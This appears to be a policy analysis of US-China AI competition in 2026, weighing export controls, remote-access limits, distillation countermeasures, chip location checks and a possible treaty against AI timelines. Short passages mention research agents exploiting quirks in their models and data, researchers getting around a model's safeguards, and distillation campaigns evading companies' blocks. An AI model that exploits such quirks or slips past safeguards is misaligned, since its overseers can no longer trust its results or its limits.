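Employees give much higher estimates of their own productivity. Anthropic staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treats as very weak evidence. OpenAI asked its researchers a better question: what would they give up to keep their coding agents for three months? The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Parrack's estimate implies, losing 30 per cent would cut speed to 84 per cent of its current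 level, which would mean that the agents make research about 1.2 times as fast. If speed rises in proportion to compute, the figure would be about 1.4 times. This rough calculation from a survey suggests a much smaller effect than the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff reported.

The companies' accounts of who directs the research also differ. Anthropic said in June, according to The Decoder, that humans made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about the research's direction. OpenAI reported in September that its agents rarely did high-level planning. In July OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the smaller model's 81-page safety document does not mention this help.

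AI is clearly speeding up research that people direct, but there is little evidence yet that it can choose what to research. Very capable AI before 2030 is therefore a serious possibility, but there is also a good chance that it will take years longer, if AI's judgment improves more slowly than its engineering.

### How much a few months are worth

Faster progress makes each month of lead worth more, but the length of the lead depends on who speeds up. If both countries speed up equally, China stays about seven months behind. If only American models improve 1.9 times as fast as before, the gap keeps growing, and after a year China would need about 18 months at its old pace to reach the level American models had reached by then.

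Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes two possible results of automating AI research. Companies might only improve today's kind of AI faster, which could matter less than many in the industry believe. Or automation might change the nature of AI and the strategic relations around it. A lead of a few months would be a commercial advantage in the first case and might decide the contest in the second.

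METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the review. If the acceleration continues and each generation of models speeds up work on the next, a month's lead could matter far more than it does now.

### Copying and compute

Since 2023, Chinese developers have usually matched American models within about seven months, partly by using those models' answers and American developers' published ideas. Secrecy could make this harder, because rivals cannot distil a model that they cannot query. The acceleration at Anthropic is clearest in models that the company finished between July and October 2026 and had not released by the time of METR's report.

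Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on similar grounds. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If rivals could use the methods once they knew them, as he evidently thinks, theft would remove much of the protection of secrecy. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND study to argue that the leading companies are not on course to secure themselves against a state.

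Some discoveries may be hard to reuse. Anthropic's agents tended to exploit quirks of the models and data they worked with, which may be why their method failed on a production model. A rival who stole that method would probably have gained little.

The evidence on compute is mixed. METR found that progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so poor judgment held them back rather than a lack of compute. If human judgment remains the scarce input, China's large number of researchers will matter more and its shortage of chips will matter less.

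But agents use a lot of compute when companies rely on them heavily. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of compute a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000. At the median rate, a researcher would use $600,000 of compute over 250 working days. OpenAI's real costs are lower than its list prices, but a Chinese company that already struggles to serve its customers could hardly give its staff as much compute. OpenAI thinks compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

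### Findings that would change the estimates

Success on open-ended research would be the best reason to expect transformative AI sooner. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and newer models. If the original authors accepted several of the agents' papers, that would remove the main evidence that AI lacks research judgment. It would have a similar effect if a model invented a training method as good as a recent human one it had never seen, or designed tests that METR's staff wanted to use. Evidence of the twofold acceleration at other companies would also support an earlier arrival, if outsiders could check it.

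Continued slow growth in agents' reliability in ordinary work would be evidence for longer timelines. If the tasks that agents at OpenAI complete 80 per cent of the time were still under an hour long at the end of 2027, while benchmark horizons had reached months, the benchmarks would be a poor guide to automation. If progress returned to its old pace once spending levelled off, that would support Imas and Garicano's explanation. Legg's forecast will also be due by the end of 2027, but a miss would be only modest evidence against him because he gave himself a 35 per cent chance of being wrong.

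## Which measures fit which timeline

In December 2026 the United States could choose between measures that would affect Chinese AI within weeks and others that would take years, without knowing when transformative AI would arrive. In 2022 Jake Sullivan had called for the largest possible lead without tying that goal to any forecast. In January 2026 he took a more conditional view in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs article written with Tal Feldman, who had built AI systems for the US government. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) ask three questions about the future and suggest a policy for each combination of answers.

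### Eight possible worlds

Three questions, each with two possible answers, define eight possible worlds. The questions are whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can copy breakthroughs easily, and whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on using AI.

| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Achievable | Hard | Racing | Tighten controls on the whole chip supply chain as far as officials can enforce them |
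| 2 | Achievable | Hard | Not racing | Protect model weights, compute and talent |
| 3 | Achievable | Easy | Racing | Use chip controls to buy time, unless China has its own source of compute |
| 4 | Achievable | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences or block others |
| 5 | Not achievable | Hard | Racing | Keep controls to slow China, without hindering American sales elsewhere |
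| 6 | Not achievable | Hard | Not racing | Give partners access but keep critical parts at home |
| 7 | Not achievable | Easy | Racing | Expect little from controls, which may even slow the spread of American AI |
| 8 | Not achievable | Easy | Not racing | Spread American and allied systems abroad |

Sullivan and Feldman discuss export controls only for the four worlds in which China is racing. In those worlds, the case for controls depends at least as much on how hard it is to catch up as on whether AI reaches superintelligence. If catching up is hard, controls are worth having with or without superintelligence, which mainly affects how strict they should be. Controls achieve much less if catching up is easy.

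Chinese developers have usually matched American models within about seven months, which suggests that catching up is fairly easy. But they have done so partly by renting American chips and copying answers from American models, and American policy can restrict both. Sullivan and Feldman accept that export controls can make catching up harder. A government therefore can't simply find out how hard it is to catch up and then choose a policy, because the policy affects the difficulty.

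The paper advises officials to choose the world they consider most likely, test each proposal against it, and then check how much damage the proposal would do in the other worlds and whether they could reverse it. The advice is sensible, but the eight worlds have no dates. World 1 covers superintelligence arriving in either 2028 or 2045, although a new equipment control would probably come too late in the first case and could matter a great deal in the second.

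### How the odds change the choice

Suppose a new limit on chip access would begin to affect Chinese models in 2029, and a new limit on chipmaking equipment in 2032. Both dates are towards the late end of Grunewald's estimates for measures adopted in December 2026. The table shows how often each measure would act in time for two officials with different AI timelines.

| | Official with short timelines | Official with long timelines |
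|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives before 2029 | 40% | 10% |
| It arrives in 2029–2031 | 30% | 20% |
| It arrives in 2032 or later | 30% | 70% |
| **Chip measure acts in time** | **60%** | **90%** |
| **Equipment measure acts in time** | **30%** | **70%** |

The chip measure acts in time more often for both officials. To be as worthwhile as the chip measure for the official with short timelines, the equipment measure would have to do twice as much good when it worked (60 / 30). For the official with long timelines, it would have to do only about 1.3 times as much good (90 / 70). The equipment measure could well meet that lower standard, because it limits the chips China can make for years.

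If China could make good substitutes for the restricted chips by 2032, the chip measure would help only if transformative AI arrived in 2029–2031. Its chance of mattering would fall to 30 per cent on the forecast of the official with short timelines and 20 per cent on the other official's. The equipment measure would then be as likely to matter as the chip measure on the first forecast and more than three times as likely on the second.

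These percentages don't reflect how much each measure achieves. A control that first takes effect in 2029 will have done little by the end of that year. The example also treats transformative AI as a single event, but dangerous hacking ability may come years before large economic effects. The official with short timelines sees a 40 per cent chance that neither measure takes effect in time, and so should care most about measures that work sooner.

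### Rented chips and enforcement

Of the hardware measures, limits on remote access act fastest. According to The Business Times, Moonshot had reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre by late November 2026.

The November rule covers rented chips by controlling hardware sent to data centres. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security control the renting directly. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, but the Senate had not passed it by late November. Without the act, the November rule remains open to challenge in court.

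The AI Overwatch Act also has provisions on remote access and was much closer to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on December 3, Senator Tim Scott became the last lawmaker to approve adding it, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not yet voted on the final text of this one. In November, the White House was advising lawmakers on the three measures without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

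The AI Overwatch Act would also forbid sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months, while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a permanent one. A ban on chip sales takes 12 to 30 months to affect new models, so an 18-month ban could expire just as it began to work. President Trump has already refused to sell these chips, so the Act's immediate effect would be to make it harder for him or a later president to reverse that decision.

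The government can also act quickly with powers it already has. On November 23, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List. The department could also withdraw licences. Lau and colleagues cite records showing that it had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026.

The main cost of limiting remote access is lost business for data centres and American suppliers. Southeast Asia already has more compute than it can rent out, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The limits also push Chinese developers towards Huawei. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that he expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen at first, but that China's AI industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. The limits are therefore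 a good policy for someone with short timelines, but questionable if timelines are long enough for China to adapt.

### Access to American models

American companies can restrict distillation without waiting for a new law. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes an Anthropic safeguard that stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation. Such edits could make a model reveal its reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model. Measures like this can delay a Chinese model within weeks or months, as they reportedly did with Zhipu's GLM-5.5.

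Chinese developers have many ways around American companies' efforts to block distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), describes networks of proxies called "transfer stations", premium subscriptions that whole teams share, and software that switches to another route when a company blocks one. Some developers also buy records of conversations from people with legitimate accounts, which American companies can hardly prevent, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

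One company's safeguards also achieve less if its competitors leave their models easy to copy. The Business Times reports that Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models when Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July to sanction companies whose distillation amounts to theft and add them to the Entity List. By mid-October the government had not added any company to the list for distillation. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen 2026) supports a pending House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and argues that it would allow more time to make American models safer.

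It is unclear how much time stopping distillation would gain. Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* reports that the agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, but Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, thinks it helped them earlier and is not the main reason for their recent progress. The article also reports legal doubts about punishing distillation. A model's answers probably don't count as intellectual property the way books do, so the government may find it easier to punish the use of fake accounts than the copying itself.

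Sanctions could cut American users off from Chinese models, many of which are cheap and open. Broad rules could also restrict ordinary uses of distillation, such as shrinking a company's own model to fit on a phone. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies warned against sweeping restrictions for this reason.

### Model weights and the June letter

A control on model weights can work only before a copy leaves the country, because nobody can recall the copy afterwards. A licence requirement also does little against theft, so protecting weights depends mostly on computer security. In December 2026 the United States had no general control on weights.

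The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic went further than a control on model weights by restricting foreigners' use of its Mythos and Fable models. The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* reported that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and officials feared that users could reach hacking abilities Anthropic had blocked. No chip control could have taken effect so quickly. The department exempted trusted partners from the Mythos restriction two weeks later and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

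The letter rested on the theory that giving a foreigner access to a model counts as an export. Mondaq notes that the Bureau had taken the opposite view of remote software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, worries that if officials regulate models through private letters, each letter becomes a precedent, and a set of rules can develop without public consultation.

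Much of the harm fell on allies. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in friendly countries lost access without warning or compensation. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, called it "a massive wake-up call". An ally that expects another cutoff has good reason to use open models it can run on its own machines, and Chinese companies make many of the best ones. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend guaranteeing allies access, which would reduce this risk but make a worldwide cutoff harder to repeat.

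Restricting access makes the most sense for a newly discovered danger, such as a model that can break into well-defended networks, because it gives defenders time to prepare. It is a poor way to preserve a lead for several years, since foreign developers will build similar models.

### Servicing and allied agreement

Restricting the servicing of chipmaking equipment could limit Chinese chip production sooner than other measures. The version of the Match Act that lawmakers cleared in December replaces the original servicing ban with a licence requirement for companies such as ASML. A presumption of denial would make the requirement almost as strict as a ban, but if officials granted licences freely, Chinese factories would keep running.

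The bill also requires the administration to negotiate with allies and then impose controls on their companies. If Congress passes it in December and keeps the original 150-day period for allies, American controls could follow around May 2027. They could start to reduce Chinese chip output that year, although spare parts would delay the effect.

The Netherlands and Japan would bear much of the cost. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026. Foreign companies may also remove American parts from their products, as happened with satellites. A former congressman who voted for the 1998 satellite rules recalls in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that foreign companies began to advertise satellites as free of controlled American parts. He opposes all three chip measures.

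The satellite example is a fair warning for ordinary parts and for machines with several foreign suppliers. It applies less to ASML's best machines, because nobody could quickly redesign them without American components. Voluntary agreements would be safer in the long run, but Tarun Chhabra complained that during the Biden years such agreements came too late.

### Location checks built into chips

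The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to mandate a way to track the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad, or to monitor the stock of them. One way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal cannot have travelled more than 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replied this quickly to a computer in Singapore could not be in China.

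The Semiconductor Industry Association calls such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia had taken a similar position in an industry group, but shortly before the December hearing it announced that foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show American auditors where the chips are. This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, though a customer who physically controls a machine may try to tamper with it.

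Location checks would help with cases like Megaspeed, where auditors could not find about 50,000 chips. They would not stop a Chinese company from renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip is where it should be. Data centres would have to identify their customers to address that. The checks also add costs for honest buyers and may make them suspect that Washington could one day switch off their chips.

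More ambitious hardware would count how many operations a chip performs, so that an inspector could tell whether someone had used it for a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop such chips and another 4 years for them to spread. If work began in December 2026, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but they are meant for finding faults, and a determined user could probably falsify their readings.

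### Retaliation through rare earths

China can answer American controls by withholding rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets, cars and weapons. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them, in response to American tariffs. The next month a shortage of magnets led Ford to close a Chicago factory for a week.

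In October 2025, soon after the United States extended the Entity List to firms partly owned by listed companies, China announced much wider restrictions, which covered even some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Both governments then suspended their new rules, long before the U.S. rule could have affected Chinese AI models.

Retaliation of this kind takes effect faster than most of the controls that provoke it. A president who tightens equipment controls may see car factories close within weeks, while the security benefits to the US come years later and are hard to see. This makes long-term controls the easiest to give up in a crisis, even for a president who believes in them. Stockpiles and mines outside China would reduce the pressure, but new mines and refineries also take years to build.

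The Match Act would make equipment controls harder to trade away, because a president cannot suspend a law as easily as a regulation. That would help keep the controls in place into the 2030s, but it would be a drawback if China offered something valuable in return for loosening them.

Beijing might also retaliate over distillation. It has threatened "countermeasures" if Washington uses the accusations to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware.

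### An agreement with China

A negotiated limit on AI development could help even if transformative AI arrived before new hardware controls had any effect. Both countries would slow or stop certain kinds of training while they worked on safety, whereas American companies that slowed down alone would use up their lead. Sullivan and Feldman consider such an agreement plausible in World 1 but fragile, because neither side would trust the other and cheating could bring a great advantage. They think it might be more viable in World 3, where both governments would fear the technology spreading to terrorists or rogue states.

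The United States and China had taken steps towards a hotline for AI incidents by November 2026 but had announced no limits on development. The main drawback of an agreement is the risk that China would secretly break it. The United States might also have to loosen some export controls to get one.

Governments could roughly check compliance without new chips. Ansari notes that large data centres use so much electricity that inspectors could detect them from their power supply or heat. Cloud companies' records also show how many chips a customer uses and for how long. In one set of tests, software distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody was trying to fool it, as a government hiding a training run would.

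Ansari argues that inspectors only need chips to show signs of tampering, not to prevent it, as in nuclear inspections. Even so, the tools a treaty most needs are the least developed. They would be easiest to introduce while a few companies in allied countries make nearly all advanced chips. As Huawei's production grows, an inspection system that covers only American-designed chips will miss more of China's compute.

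### Evidence that should change the policy

Sullivan and Feldman recommend preparing a plan for each world and watching for signs of a shift from one to another. The findings below would justify changing the mix of measures.

| Evidence | Change in policy |
|---|---|
| Experts accept AI agents' open-ended research, or a developer automates most of its research | Act faster: end chip sales and rentals to Chinese developers, restrict the newest models and seek an agreement with Beijing |
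| A Chinese developer trains a model near the frontier entirely on Chinese chips | Act differently: rely less on chip bans and more on equipment, memory and servicing controls |
| Chinese progress slows because of safeguards against distillation, before the limits on rented chips take effect | Act differently: put more effort into protecting American models |
| Agents stay unreliable in ordinary work through 2027 while spending on AI levels off | Act more slowly: favour lasting equipment controls and allied consent over emergency restrictions |
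| An AI accident alarms both governments | Act differently: offer limits on development with inspections |

Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of Western hardware. Chan considers models trained entirely on Chinese chips the real benchmark. If the chips perform well in such training, the world would be closer to the version of World 3 in which Sullivan and Feldman expect chip controls to be essentially useless.

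A government that waits for clear evidence may not have time to use it. Waiting works only if the warning comes earlier than the measure's time to effect:

Warning time > time to effect

Amodei feared in September 2026 that a dangerous group of agents might appear within 6 to 12 months. A new ban on chip sales takes at least 12 months to affect new models, so a ban prompted by such a warning would come too late even if the warning were correct. Restricting model access or remote access could still work.

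In the example of the two officials, delay also makes the chip measure less likely to act in time. If arrival is equally likely in each year from 2029 to 2031, a one-year delay lowers the chance from 60 to 50 per cent for the official with short timelines and from 90 to about 83 per cent for the other. Chinese companies can also use the year to stockpile, as they did before the equipment and memory controls, and the United States cannot take back machines or chips it has already sold.

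The effects of acting early are also hard to reverse, because customers who learn to use Huawei's chips may never return to Nvidia. This is a weaker reason to wait than it was in 2022. Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying American chips even when Washington allowed it, so continued sales would preserve less of China's dependence on them.

The case for starting now is clearest for research on chips that inspectors can check. The results could support either stricter controls or an agreement, and the research doesn't commit the government to either. Such chips take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, so a government that starts only when it wants a treaty will have to negotiate without them.
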